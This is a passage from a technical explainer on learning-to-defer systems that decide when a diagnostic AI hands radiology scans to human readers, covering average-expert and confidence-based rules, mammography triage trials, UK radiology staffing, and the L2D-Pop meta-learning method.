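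Suppose a system learned from the 8-year reader, but the 22-year reader is on duty. On a scan with a 25% probability of tuberculosis, the classifier would be right 75% of the time by answering "no". The system defers because the 8-year reader would be right 80% of the time, but the 22-year reader is right only 68% of the time.

A hospital might still prefer the second reader, since missing tuberculosis can be worse than ordering an unnecessary test. The standard L2D loss counts both errors equally, so it penalizes a reader's caution even though that caution may be deliberate. A hospital that cares more about misses would have to weight them more heavily in the loss, which would change the ranges in the table.

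### Differences in what each reader is good at

A mismatch is most harmful when two readers have opposite strengths, like the hypothetical radiologists, one of whom excelled at fractures and the other at interstitial disease. The evidence for opposite strengths is weaker within chest X-rays than across radiology as a whole.

Yu and colleagues found that a radiologist's errors on one set of cases predicted their errors on another for most findings, but not for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), pneumothorax (air around the lung) or shoulder fractures. A change of reader would also matter much more for some findings than for others. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the group with the lowest initial error later had an average error of 16 points, and the group with the highest had 41. For pneumothorax, every group's later error was below 1.5 points. These figures do not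 establish that readers have opposite strengths, because a radiologist who is good at everything would also show consistent results on each finding.

Specialization is much clearer across parts of the body. Most UK radiologists concentrate on image-guided procedures or on one or two diagnostic areas, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. A gastrointestinal radiologist and a neuroradiologist are unlikely to be able to cover fully for each other. A system that handles abdominal and brain scans would need quite different rules for deferring to these two people, even if they were equally accurate on their usual cases.

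### Do experience and certificates predict accuracy?

Tailor and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to give a rejector information about an expert is to list facts such as years of practice, training and certificates, and the quality of past diagnoses. Years of practice and certificates are attractive because a hospital can look them up before a stand-in has read any scans.

Yu and colleagues tested how well three such facts predicted the benefit that each of 136 radiologists got from AI assistance, measured as a reduction in error. The facts were years of experience, specialization in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. Splitting the radiologists in half by their true benefit would have produced one half that gained 0.47 points on average and another that lost 0.36. When they were split by the benefit predicted from all three facts, the half with the higher predicted benefit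 gained 0.07 points and the other half gained 0.09, so the facts did not help identify who would benefit more.

This doesn't quite test Tailor and colleagues' suggestion, because the rejector needs to know how accurate a radiologist is without the AI. Years of practice could predict that accuracy without predicting how much a radiologist gains from AI.

The evidence on whether AI helps radiologists is also mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), AI raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.3% over 240 examinations, and the least experienced radiologists improved most, but the overall gain was not statistically significant. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast X-rays, found no significant gain for either junior or senior readers. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models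 on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), physicians given step-by-step explanations tended to be the most accurate, both in the group with less than 12 years in radiology and in the group with more.

Martin found that the benefit was easier to predict from a radiologist's accuracy and calibration on unassisted readings of other patients. Calibration here means how closely the radiologist's average confidence matched that accuracy. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI than equally well-calibrated colleagues. Those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight. Neither trait would appear on a CV, and measuring them requires cases with known answers.

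There is less evidence on whether experience predicts accuracy itself. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) compared results across many studies of physicians who read scans with AI assistance. Seniority alone did not significantly predict how well they did. After adjusting for the type of scan, junior physicians did worse than senior experts. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were lower by a factor of about 11 on the paper's combined measure, though the factor could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 59. The comparison is also between studies, which may differ in other ways.

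The tuberculosis readers show why years of practice are a poor substitute for measuring a reader's accuracy. The 8-year reader missed 15 patients with the disease, the 15-year reader missed 17 and the 22-year reader missed 9. Three readers are too few to establish a trend, but a rejector that ranked them by experience would have put the first two in the wrong order.

Experience may well separate trainees from specialists but be a poor guide to which of two qualified colleagues is better. A certificate cannot distinguish between a hospital's readers if the hospital requires it of all of them. A specialist qualification could at least suggest which cases someone handles well. Yu and colleagues' negative result on chest specialists does not contradict this, because it concerns only the benefit from AI.

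The quality of past diagnoses is the best-supported fact on Tailor and colleagues' list, because weaker readers in Yu and colleagues' data stayed weaker on new cases. It is also the hardest to obtain for a stand-in, and a small sample can mislead. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a few scans will probably do better on the next few without having improved. When Yu and colleagues deliberately measured initial error and the benefit from AI on the same cases, they found a strong but false association between the two, which was no longer significant when they used separate cases. A hospital assessing a newcomer should likewise check its estimate on scans it did not use to make that estimate.

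### How often someone new reads the scan

For its 2025 census, the Royal College of Radiologists collected returns from every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The College estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a shortage equal to 2,313 full-time posts. (Consultants are senior doctors, most of whom have completed specialist training.) It expects the shortfall to reach 40% by 2030 without further action. Hospitals cover part of the gap with temporary doctors and outside companies.

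Locums (temporary doctors) make up 10% of consultant radiologists, with 8% in large, specialist and teaching hospitals and 19% in small acute hospitals. Their numbers grew by an average of 13.1% a year from 2020, but by only 2.3% in the latest year, possibly because the government cut spending on agency staff.

Outsourcing affects more scans. Heads of department estimate that teleradiology companies report on 28% of CT scans and 24% of MRI scans. If locums read 10% of the remaining CT scans, in line with their share of the workforce, a hospital's permanent staff would read about 65% of its CT scans. Agarwal and colleagues note that hospitals in the United States also routinely use teleradiology companies, even when they have their own on-call radiologists. All the participants in their experiment routinely read scans of American patients, though only about 14% were based in the United States.

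Some of these readers wouldn't be unseen experts in the L2D sense. A locum might stay long enough to supply demonstrations, and many NHS radiologists also work for teleradiology companies, so an L2D system might already have data on them. But the system can't use its data on a particular reader unless the company tells the hospital who will read the scan.

Permanent staff change as well. About 3.1% of consultant radiologists left the NHS in 2025 while the permanent workforce grew by 4.3%, so roughly 7% of permanent consultants had joined within the year. At that rate, about a fifth of the staff would be new three years after a hospital trained its system, not counting people who moved between NHS hospitals. Turnover is higher in small acute hospitals, where 5% of consultants leave in an average year. Part-time work also increases the number of people on a rota. 41% of consultants work less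 than full time, and the College expects half to do so by 2030.

Small hospitals face the problem most often because they rely most on locums and lose permanent staff fastest. They probably also have the fewest radiologists to supply new training data.

Locums also differ from the people they replace. Generalists make up 34% of locum consultants but only 4% of permanent ones. About 85% of locums earned their medical degree abroad, compared with 38% of consultants. A foreign degree does not imply lower accuracy, and the VinMec group did about as well as the teleradiologists. But the difference in where they studied weakens the argument that everyone has had similar training, and the difference in specialization suggests that a locum's strengths will often not match those of the permanent staff. If a system is trained only on permanent specialists, locums are not a random sample from the population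 it learned from.

In the census, 86% of department heads expressed concern about the quality of outsourced reports, and 90% about the extra work that outsourcing causes, such as double-checking. One described "many suboptimal reports needing second reads" in anonymous comments published by the Royal College of Radiologists. These are opinions rather than measurements of accuracy. The census suggests that external reports attract distrust whoever writes them, partly because reporting styles differ.

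### Is shared training enough?

Radiologists share training but still differ too much for a rule fitted to one to work reliably with another. Yu and colleagues' data give a rough idea of the possible loss. Two radiologists at opposite ends of the middle half are 15.3 points apart in sensitivity and 4.0 points apart in specificity. If the same person is better on both, their chances of being right differ by almost 10 points when an image has a 50% probability of showing a finding, and by less than 5 points when the probability is 5%. The loss from using one reader's rule with the other cannot exceed these differences. It would usually be smaller, because the rules often agree and readers who detect more findings tend to raise more false alarms.

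The AI's accuracy determines how often the rules disagree. If 22% of radiologists beat the AI overall, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen radiologists beats it is 2 × 0.22 × 0.78, or about 34%. In these pairs, the better reader should usually receive many more cases. In the remaining pairs, the two rules may still differ on particular kinds of image, but swapping one reader for the other is less likely to do serious harm.

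If a hospital asked its best radiologist to supply the demonstrations, as it naturally might, the system would learn to defer often and would send most stand-ins cases that the AI could have handled better. The different groups have similar averages, which suggests that a rule fitted to the typical radiologist would transfer better, although it would defer too rarely to the best readers.

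## Can the system do without knowing which expert is available?

A hospital that can't predict who will be on duty could use a deferral rule that ignores which individual expert is available. It could fit the rejector to the average of many experts, or defer whenever the classifier is unsure, without considering the experts at all. Either rule can stay in place when the staff change.

### Training on the average expert

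Tailor and colleagues describe the average expert as the natural way to apply ordinary L2D to a changing staff. Write q_e(x) for the chance that expert e is right on case x. The average expert is a fictional reader whose chance of being right is the mean over everyone who might be on duty:

q_avg(x) = mean of q_e(x) over the population of experts.

Tailor and colleagues call this the marginal probability of correctness. The rule has the same form as before:

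defer when q_avg(x) ≥ c(x).

A rejector that receives only the image has to make the same choice whichever expert is on duty. If it keeps the case, the chance of a right answer is at most c(x). If it defers, the case goes to a random member of the population, who is right with probability q_avg(x). Choosing the option with the higher of these two values on every case gives the highest accuracy possible without information about the expert.

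Training needs only a small change to the softmax loss. The share of experts who were right replaces the yes-or-no term:

− log p_y(x) − (share of experts who were right on x) · log p_defer(x).

If seven of ten radiologists read an image correctly, the second term has a weight of 0.7. Mozannar and Sontag derived their original loss from a more general one in which every possible output has its own penalty, so the weight can be a fraction as well as 0 or 1. When the weighted loss is minimized, the defer output is q_avg(x) / (1 + q_avg(x)), and the trained system defers exactly when the rule above requires it.

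The method also works with one reading per image, which is less expensive than ten. If the radiologist is chosen at random, the share is always 0 or 1 and the loss becomes the ordinary one. Over many similar images the zeros and ones still average out to q_avg(x), with more noise. A hospital that trains an ordinary L2D system on its pooled past decisions therefore gets something like an average-expert system, even if it didn't intend to. But real departments don't assign cases at random. If neuroradiologists read most of the head scans, the pooled records mostly reflect how well neuroradiologists read them, and the system will defer too many head scans when a chest specialist is covering.

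### What the system loses by not knowing

Suppose another system could see who was on duty and apply that person's own best rule. With expert e, its chance of being right on case x would be the larger of c(x) and q_e(x). Its average advantage over the average-expert rule is the value of knowing the expert:

V(x) = mean of max(c(x), q_e(x)) − max(c(x), q_avg(x)).

V(x) is never negative. For every expert, max(c(x), q_e(x)) is at least c(x) and at least q_e(x), so its mean over experts is at least c(x) and at least q_avg(x). V(x) is zero if every expert is at least as good as the classifier on the case, because both terms then equal q_avg(x). It is also zero if no expert is better than the classifier, because both terms then equal c(x).

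Knowing which expert is available helps only when some experts are better than the classifier and others are worse. In that case, the average-expert rule either over-defers or under-defers, whichever reduces average performance less, and V(x) is the size of that reduction. V(x) is largest when the classifier is exactly as good as the average expert. For two experts who are equally likely to be on duty, it is at most a quarter of the performance gap between them.

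In the invented hospital, suppose radiologists A and B each work half the shifts. Their average accuracy on fractures is 82.5%, against 80% for the AI, so the average-expert rule defers fractures. On interstitial disease they average 75%, against the AI's 77%, so the AI keeps those cases. A system trained on A alone would follow the same rule. Over both readers' shifts, this rule averages 89.2%, compared with 91.4% for a rule that adapted to the reader and 88.55% for the AI alone. The average-expert rule therefore achieves only about a fifth of the improvement possible from deferral.

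The result also depends on the rota. If B worked two thirds of the shifts, the readers' average would fall to 78.3% on fractures and rise to 80% on interstitial disease. The best single rule would then have the system read fractures itself and defer interstitial disease. Developers would need to weight each expert by the share of cases they will receive rather than by the number of demonstrations they supplied. Otherwise a locum who covers many shifts but has supplied few demonstrations would have little influence on the rule.

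Knowing which radiologist is on duty may help only modestly with real readers. In Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray data, when a finding had a 50% chance of being present, readers at the 25th and 75th percentiles differed by almost 10 percentage points in their chance of being right. If these two readers shared the shifts equally, knowing which one was present would be worth at most 2.5 points on such an image. This estimate assumes that each reader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on every image, so it leaves out specialization. Tailor and colleagues' three simulated experts differed far more, and in the cluster where the classifier could only guess, knowing the expert would be worth about 16 points.

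Even a system that adapts to individual experts needs a rule for someone it has no information about. Tailor and colleagues suggest treating that person as the average expert. But one of their adaptive systems, which is designed to use a few example decisions from each expert, kept nearly 99% of cases when it received none. They call this "a safe decision". Keeping cases guarantees roughly the accuracy of the AI alone, but it is more dangerous than deferring when the AI is weaker than every available expert.

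### Deferring whenever the classifier is unsure

Confidence-only deferral is Chow's rejection rule with a human receiving the rejected cases. The system defers when the classifier's confidence c(x) falls below a fixed threshold. Training the classifier requires no expert decisions, although developers may use some to choose the threshold. A hospital can add the rule to a commercial AI that it has no right to modify. New radiologists can start immediately, and the hospital does not have to track each one's mistakes.

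The average-expert rule can also come close to the best available rule. The three radiologists who read chest CT scans for tuberculosis should mostly receive the same scans. All three beat the classifier when the probability of disease is between 31% and 70%, and none does below 19% or above 79%, so the reader's identity matters only between 19% and 31% and between 70% and 79%. If the three were equally likely to be on duty, the rule would defer scans with a probability between 26% and 75%, which is almost the same as deferring whenever the classifier's confidence is below 75%. On a scan with a 25% probability of tuberculosis, knowing the reader would add 1.6 points.

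These calculations again treat each reader's two rates as fixed. Confidence-only deferral does worse when the kinds of cases that are hard for the classifier are also hard for the readers. In the invented hospital, the AI is less sure about interstitial disease than about fractures, so any threshold that defers the fractures also defers the interstitial disease, and the best threshold defers both.

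| Rule | A on duty | B on duty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the reader | 92.3% | 90.5% | 91.4% |
| Average expert | 92.3% | 86.05% | 89.2% |
| Confidence only | 89.75% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| AI alone | 88.55% | 88.55% | 88.55% |

Confidence-only deferral performs slightly worse overall than the average-expert rule, but its performance varies much less between radiologists because each one gets one group of cases they read well and one they read badly. This balance is partly an accident of the numbers chosen. Confidence-only deferral is still worse than the AI alone when B is on duty.

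### How radiology systems route cases

CoDoC, a deferral system from Google, shows how similar the two approaches can be. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues first described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2023. CoDoC attaches to an existing diagnostic AI and receives only that AI's confidence score, not the image. It learns from past cases where the score, the true diagnosis and the clinician's decision are known. At each score, it compares the AI's past performance with the clinicians', using adjustable weights for missed disease and false alarms, and defers where the clinicians did better. Because it pools the clinicians' decisions and doesn't model individuals, this is in effect the average-expert rule applied to the AI's score instead of the image.

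On mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, CoDoC with deferral to the usual pair of readers cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading alone, with equivalent cancer detection and 66% less work for clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with individual readers whose decisions it had not been trained on. It improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every reader, with average gains of 5.4 percentage points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. This is encouraging evidence about unseen experts, and it comes from real clinicians. But the comparison is with each reader working alone, so it doesn't show how much more a rule fitted to that reader would have gained, or whether the AI alone would have served some readers' patients better.

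Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC, which defers by confidence, on tuberculosis detection using chest X-rays from Bangladesh and five commercial AIs. It raised specificity above that of the AI alone by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the products, but gave no improvement for the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule was possible, they let the system train on the test cases and choose up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even then there was almost no gain. This result applies to the radiologists' pooled decisions. It does not rule out a gain from knowing which radiologist is reading, because one radiologist can be better than the AI on some cases even if the pool is worse at every score.

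CoDoC can be refitted to a hospital but not to an individual expert. The underlying mammography AI was less accurate on an American population it had not trained on, but refitting the deferral part on local cases produced a system that beat both the AI and the local readers. Dvijotham and colleagues report an improvement with as few as 40 local cases. All of these tests used historical records, and *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes the work as purely theoretical, with no research in real clinics.

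In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) tested a simpler rule on German records. The AI decides mammograms whose scores fall below a lower threshold (clearly normal) or above an upper one (clearly suspicious), and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers chose the thresholds based on the combined performance of the AI and the radiologists, without modeling any particular reader. For each mammogram, they drew one of two anonymous readers' decisions at random, so the human half of the system is an average expert almost by definition.

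They then applied the same thresholds at two new screening sites with different radiologists. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist there, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. Combining the AI with the radiologists still improved on the radiologists alone by 2.6 points in sensitivity and 1.0 in specificity, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the examinations. The AI outperformed the radiologists on the cases where it was most confident. If it outperforms every radiologist on those cases, the system loses no accuracy there by ignoring who is on duty. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision.

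A more recent deferral rule follows the same pattern, using the AI's prediction and its certainty but no information about the reader. In a 2025 study of 41,469 Dutch mammograms, Verboom and colleagues let the AI decide only when a separate measure of uncertainty was low, and otherwise used the decisions of two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, and that cancer detection and recalls stayed close to those of standard double reading.

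A Spanish trial published in March 2026 applied a similar idea. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes how the AI excluded about two thirds of examinations as low-risk and radiologists read the rest. The trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut National du Cancer, reports that detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women and that the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. However, recalls rose by 14.8% and failed the trial's test for being no worse than usual. Here too, whether a human reads the scan depends on the AI's risk assessment and not on which human is available.

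The largest change to practice may come from MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial in which at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Screening this way reduced the reading workload by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, but not which ones. The radiologists also had the AI's assistance, so the extra cancers can't be attributed to routing alone.

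*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews six studies that used AI for triage, and in all six the routing rule depends only on the AI's score. One 2019 study came closest to fitting the rule to its readers, by setting the cutoff at the lowest score that still covered every cancer the radiologists had found in a validation set. Pooled across studies, triage left cancer detection unchanged and reduced recalls by 11%. The studies compare AI routing with ordinary screening, so they can't measure the added benefit of a rule that also depended on who was reading. That benefit may be small where two people read each difficult case and a third settles disagreements, since such a group probably varies less than a single reader does.

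An on-call radiologist reading chest X-rays usually has no such backup. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, found that AI could handle 54.8% of X-rays without a radiologist in a real-world study of over half a million. The AIs' average sensitivity across studies was 97.8%, while radiologists' ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. Sensitivity alone doesn't prove the AI is better than every reader, because developers can raise it by accepting more false alarms. The other 45% of X-rays still go to whoever is on shift, including any the AI would have read better.

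## Can the system adapt to a new expert from a few example decisions?

A hospital's system could use evidence of how well the radiologist on shift reads scans to choose which cases to hand over. In learning to defer to a population (L2D-Pop), which Tailor and colleagues presented at the AISTATS machine learning conference in May 2024, that evidence is a small sample of the new expert's decisions. Developers train one system on demonstrations from several experts, and the system then uses the sample to adjust its deferral rule to each newcomer.

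### The population model

In ordinary L2D, every recorded decision comes from the same source. Tailor and colleagues split the process into two stages:

1. Draw an expert e at random from a population of experts.
2. Draw that expert's decision m, with probabilities that depend on the case x, its true label y and the expert e.

In a radiology department, the first stage determines who is on duty and the second determines what that person reports. In the model, the population of experts is unlimited, so the expert available when the system is used is normally someone who supplied no training data.

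The method assumes that newcomers come from the same population as the training experts and that this population does not change. A newcomer can differ from every training expert, but the training experts should represent how people in the population vary. If one radiologist in five is weak on fractures, a training group of thirty radiologists will probably include about six with that weakness. UK locums may not fit the assumption, because the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census found a much larger share of generalists among locum consultants than among permanent ones.

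The loss has the same form as before, except that the rejector now has a second input:

L(h, r) = E { (1 − r(x, e)) · I(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x, e) · I(m ≠ y) }

We now average over experts as well as cases. For any one expert, the case-by-case argument still says to defer when q_e(x) ≥ c(x), where q_e(x) is that expert's chance of being right on case x. The best classifier is the same for every expert.

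A multi-expert system needs a separate output for each expert. L2D-Pop has a single defer output whose value depends on a description of the expert, so the network stays the same size however many experts join.

### One classifier for all experts

Write ψ_e for the description of expert e, which is a list of numbers. For a case that several experts have read, the softmax loss becomes a sum over those experts:

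sum over e of [ − log p_y(x, ψ_e) − I(m_e = y) · log p_defer(x, ψ_e) ].

The label scores g_k(x) depend only on the image, while the defer score g_defer(x, ψ_e) also depends on the expert. The softmax denominator includes the defer score, so the label outputs still change from one expert to another.

The number of experts can vary from case to case, and two cases can have entirely different experts. This suits hospital records better than a loss that requires every expert to read every case. But the label term appears once per reading, so an image with five readings counts five times in training the classifier. If a department gets second readings only for difficult scans, those scans will have extra weight.

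It isn't obvious that one set of label scores can suit every expert. At the minimum for a single expert, the outputs must be P(k|x) / (1 + q_e(x)) for each label and q_e(x) / (1 + q_e(x)) for deferral, and these values differ between experts. But softmax outputs depend only on the proportions between the exponentials of the scores. Suppose that training reaches

exp(g_k(x)) = P(k|x) for every label k, and

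exp(g_defer(x, ψ_e)) = q_e(x) for every expert e.

For each expert, the exponentials add up to 1 + q_e(x), and dividing by this total gives the required outputs. Each expert's part of the loss is then at its minimum, so the sum is too. The system defers when q_e(x) is at least as large as the largest label probability, which is the best rule.

For the earlier image with an 80% probability of pneumonia, the exponentials for the two labels are 0.8 and 0.2, whichever radiologist is on duty. The third exponential is 0.9 for the radiologist who is right 90% of the time and 0.7 for the one who is right 70% of the time. Dividing by the totals, 1.9 and 1.7, gives the same outputs as two separately trained systems, so the system defers to the first radiologist but not to the second.

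The appendix to Tailor and colleagues' paper mistakenly gives the denominators as 1 − q_e(x). The three outputs for the first radiologist would then be 8, 2 and 9, but softmax outputs must add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick give the correct denominator, 1 + q, for the single-expert loss. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because the rule compares outputs that share a denominator.

### Warm-up diagnoses

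The proof assumes that ψ_e captures everything relevant about the expert. Tailor and colleagues get ψ_e from a context set, which is a few demonstrations from the expert now available. A radiologist could supply one by diagnosing a few historical scans as a warm-up before a shift. The scans need known diagnoses, the readings should be recent, and the set should be as large as possible without taking too much of the radiologist's time.

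A context set never determines q_e(x) exactly. In an invented example, half of all radiologists read a certain kind of image correctly 90% of the time, the other half 70% of the time, and the AI 80% of the time. A new radiologist reads five such images. If all five readings are correct, the chance that they belong to the better half rises from 50% to 78%. Their expected accuracy is then 86%, so the system should defer to them. If they make one mistake, the chance is 48% and their expected accuracy is 79.5%, so the AI should keep the case.

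The population loss encourages this kind of weighing. It is lowest when the defer score matches the fraction correct among training readings with similar images and context sets. A well-trained rejector therefore relies mostly on what is typical of the population when the context set contains little information about the expert, and on the expert's own record when it contains a lot. With no examples, the ideal rejector follows the average-expert rule.

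### From examples to a deferral rule

Tailor and colleagues tried several ways of using the context set. All are forms of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many related tasks, here one per expert, so that it can learn a new one from little data.

**Fine-tuning** starts from a system trained on the average expert and takes a few gradient steps on the ordinary softmax loss, using only the newcomer's context set. Each step raises the defer output on images like those the newcomer read correctly. In the experiments, only the network's final layer changed, over 1 to 20 steps. It is hard to change the rule enough to fit the newcomer without overfitting to a handful of cases. The final layer also produces the label scores, so fine-tuning can change the classifier too.

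**Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML)**, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, rehearses fine-tuning during training:

1. Make a copy of the shared rejector for each training expert.
2. Adjust each copy with a few gradient steps on that expert's context set.
3. Measure how well the adjusted copies do on further cases.
4. Change the shared rejector and the classifier so that the adjusted copies would do better.

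Repeating this produces a starting point from which a few steps lead to a good rule for most experts. Balancing the classifier and the rejector was difficult in practice. The networks also used batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from a group of cases. This worked badly with MAML because the tests presented cases one at a time. Tailor and colleagues had to use a different kind of normalization, which made the classifiers less accurate. Training on traffic signs was also unstable at some settings. With MAML, experts were right more often on the cases they received than with plain fine-tuning, but MAML's gains in system accuracy came largely from a better classifier.

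**A set encoder** needs no gradient steps in use. For each example in the context set, a small network takes the image's features, the true label and the expert's answer, and turns them into 128 numbers, r_b. The description of the expert is their average over the B examples:

ψ_e = (r_1 + … + r_B) / B.

The rejector computes the defer score from the new image's features and the average of the encoded examples, so the order of the examples makes no difference. The encoder and the rejector train together, with a fresh context set of examples drawn each time. This design comes from a family of models called neural processes.

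An average can hold a lot of detail about a person's strengths. For instance, one of the 128 numbers could be 1 when the image shows a fracture and 0 otherwise, and another could be 1 only when the image shows a fracture and the expert was right. Dividing the average of the second by the average of the first gives the expert's accuracy on fractures. A few dozen numbers could record this accuracy for every diagnosis.

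**Attention** is useful for strengths that the labels don't separate. Suppose a radiologist reads wrist fractures well and hip fractures badly, but the label for both is "fracture". A tally by label would mix the two. With attention, the description depends on the new image:

ψ_e(x) = w_1(x) · r_1 + … + w_B(x) · r_B,

where the weights add up to 1 and training can make them larger for examples that resemble x. For a new wrist X-ray, the system can then concentrate on the radiologist's earlier readings of wrists. This makes the evidence more relevant but also reduces the number of examples behind it.

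### Tests with simulated specialists

Tailor and colleagues tested fine-tuning and the set encoder on CIFAR-10, on photographs of 43 classes of traffic signs, and on HAM10000, which contains images of seven types of skin lesion. The context sets had 50 examples for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. Each simulated expert was always right on their specialty, which was one class, or five classes for traffic signs. On other classes, they were right with overlap probability p and otherwise guessed at random.

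The baseline was an ordinary L2D system trained on the average expert. At low p, when the experts were most specialized, L2D-Pop was clearly better at choosing which cases to defer. The experts were right on more of the cases they received, and system accuracy was higher. The set encoder improved on the baseline more than fine-tuning did. The advantage shrank as p rose, as expected, because a rule for the average expert suits everyone when all experts are alike.

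The setting p also changes how accurate the experts are. The figures below follow from the design of the CIFAR-10 experts, assuming that a random guess is right one time in ten.

| p | Right outside specialty | Right overall | Chance of getting five images outside specialty all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 27% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 46% | 51% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 84% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 95.5% | 96% | 79% |

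L2D-Pop had its clearest advantage at p = 0.1, where the experts were wrong on nearly three quarters of all images. If the classifier's mistakes were spread evenly over the classes, even a perfect rejector could use these experts to correct only about 27% of those mistakes. For a classifier that is right 90% of the time, this would add at most 2.7 percentage points to its accuracy. Any larger lead for L2D-Pop over the average-expert system would have to come from a better classifier or from the average-expert system's mistakes in deferring.

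As the last column shows, a specialist is easy to spot at low p. A CIFAR-10 context set has an average of five images per class. An expert who gets all five right in some class almost certainly specializes in it when p is 0.1, but not when p is 0.8. Real radiologists are harder to tell apart. In Yu and colleagues' chest X-ray data, the middle half of readers spanned 15.3 percentage points in sensitivity. If a reader truly detects 60% of findings and 25 of 50 warm-up X-rays show one, the reader's measured sensitivity would typically be off by about 10 points. A context set of that size could separate very good readers from very bad ones, but it would often rank two ordinary readers in the wrong order.

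Traffic signs are difficult for a different reason. A context set of 50 examples spread over 43 classes has, on average, little more than one example per class. If all signs were equally common, any given sign would be missing from 31% of context sets, and the system would have to decide whether to defer on that sign without any example of how the expert labels it.

Some of the advantage depended on how many cases the expert could take, which matters for a hospital whose radiologists have little spare time. When Tailor and colleagues capped the share of deferred cases, fine-tuning stayed competitive with the average-expert system over a range of caps. On traffic signs and skin lesions, the set encoder stayed competitive over that range only at p = 0.1, and it was more sensitive to the cap when the experts were more alike.

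The test of attention used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five. The system had to name only the group. Each simulated expert was perfect on three of the five classes in each of four groups. On the other two classes in those groups, the expert was right with probability p and otherwise guessed, and on all other groups it always guessed. The context sets gave only the group label, so the system could find an expert's exact strengths only by comparing images. With 100 examples, it had an average of one per class. Attention improved on the plain set encoder and did much better than fine-tuning. However, the experts were designed so that they could be right on no more than about a quarter of all images.

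The methods also differed in speed on this task:

| System | Training time per pass through the data | Prediction time for 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 40.5 s | 9.8 s |
| Fine-tuning | 40.5 s | 248 s |
| Set encoder | 148.9 s | 14.6 s |
| Set encoder with attention | 163.3 s | 15.1 s |

Fine-tuning added about 0.4 seconds per change of expert, not counting the search for good settings. The total time looks far too long because the expert changed after every eight images, so the system had to adapt 625 times. A hospital that adapted its system once per shift would hardly notice the delay, so accuracy is a better reason than speed to prefer the set encoder.

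### How new were the new experts?

Tailor and colleagues trained each system on ten simulated experts. For testing, they replaced five of these with new ones, then picked one of the ten at random for each image. Half of the test experts had therefore been used in training, and the reported accuracies combine results for the old and new experts.

Many of the new experts also had the same specialty as a training expert. Each expert has one specialty, so there are only seven kinds of expert on HAM10000 and ten on CIFAR-10. If each specialty is drawn independently at random, a group of ten training experts has a 79% chance of including a specialist in any given lesion type and a 65% chance of including one in any given CIFAR-10 class. Only about 11% of the skin lesions and 17% of the CIFAR-10 images would then go to an expert whose specialty was absent from training.

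Traffic signs are a stronger test. There are 962,598 ways to choose five classes out of 43, so a new expert almost certainly has a new combination of specialties. However, each of the five signs has about a 71% chance of being a specialty of at least one training expert.

The system receives no names, so even when an expert also appeared in training, it has to work out that expert's specialty from a new context set. The tests show that L2D-Pop can recognize a familiar pattern of strengths from new examples. That would be enough for a hospital whose newcomers mostly resemble its existing staff. The tests are weaker evidence that L2D-Pop can adapt to a newcomer with an unfamiliar pattern, and *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* identifies such experts as a potential weakness of the method.

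### When there is no context set

A stand-in may start work before making any warm-up diagnoses. A fine-tuned system can then stay unchanged and treat the person as the average expert. A set encoder won't necessarily do this, because it is always trained with a context set. When Tailor and colleagues tested a set encoder on CIFAR-10 without example decisions, using zeros in place of the missing expert description, it kept nearly 99% of cases.

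Whether the system was right to keep almost every image depends on how accurate the experts were, and the paper is inconsistent about that. The appendix describes a test with the most diverse experts and gives p as 0.95, but in the main text p = 0.95 makes the experts nearly identical and p = 0.1 makes them most diverse. If p was 0.1, the average expert was right on only 27% of images, so keeping almost all of them was sensible. If p was 0.95, the average expert was right on 96%, and the system probably kept many difficult images that any of the experts would have read better.

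Either way, training did not teach the system to handle these cases itself. A different network might defer every case when given a row of zeros. Developers could fall back on a separate average-expert system, as Tailor and colleagues suggest, or they could leave out some context sets during training so that the encoder learns what to do without one.

### Training with fewer demonstrations

L2D-Pop needs only a few example decisions from a new expert, but it needs many from the experts used in training. In the traffic-sign experiment, ten simulated experts labeled 10,000 images each, for a total of 100,000 decisions. On CIFAR-10, the total was 450,000. Simulated decisions are free to generate, but few hospitals could collect this many readings from radiologists.

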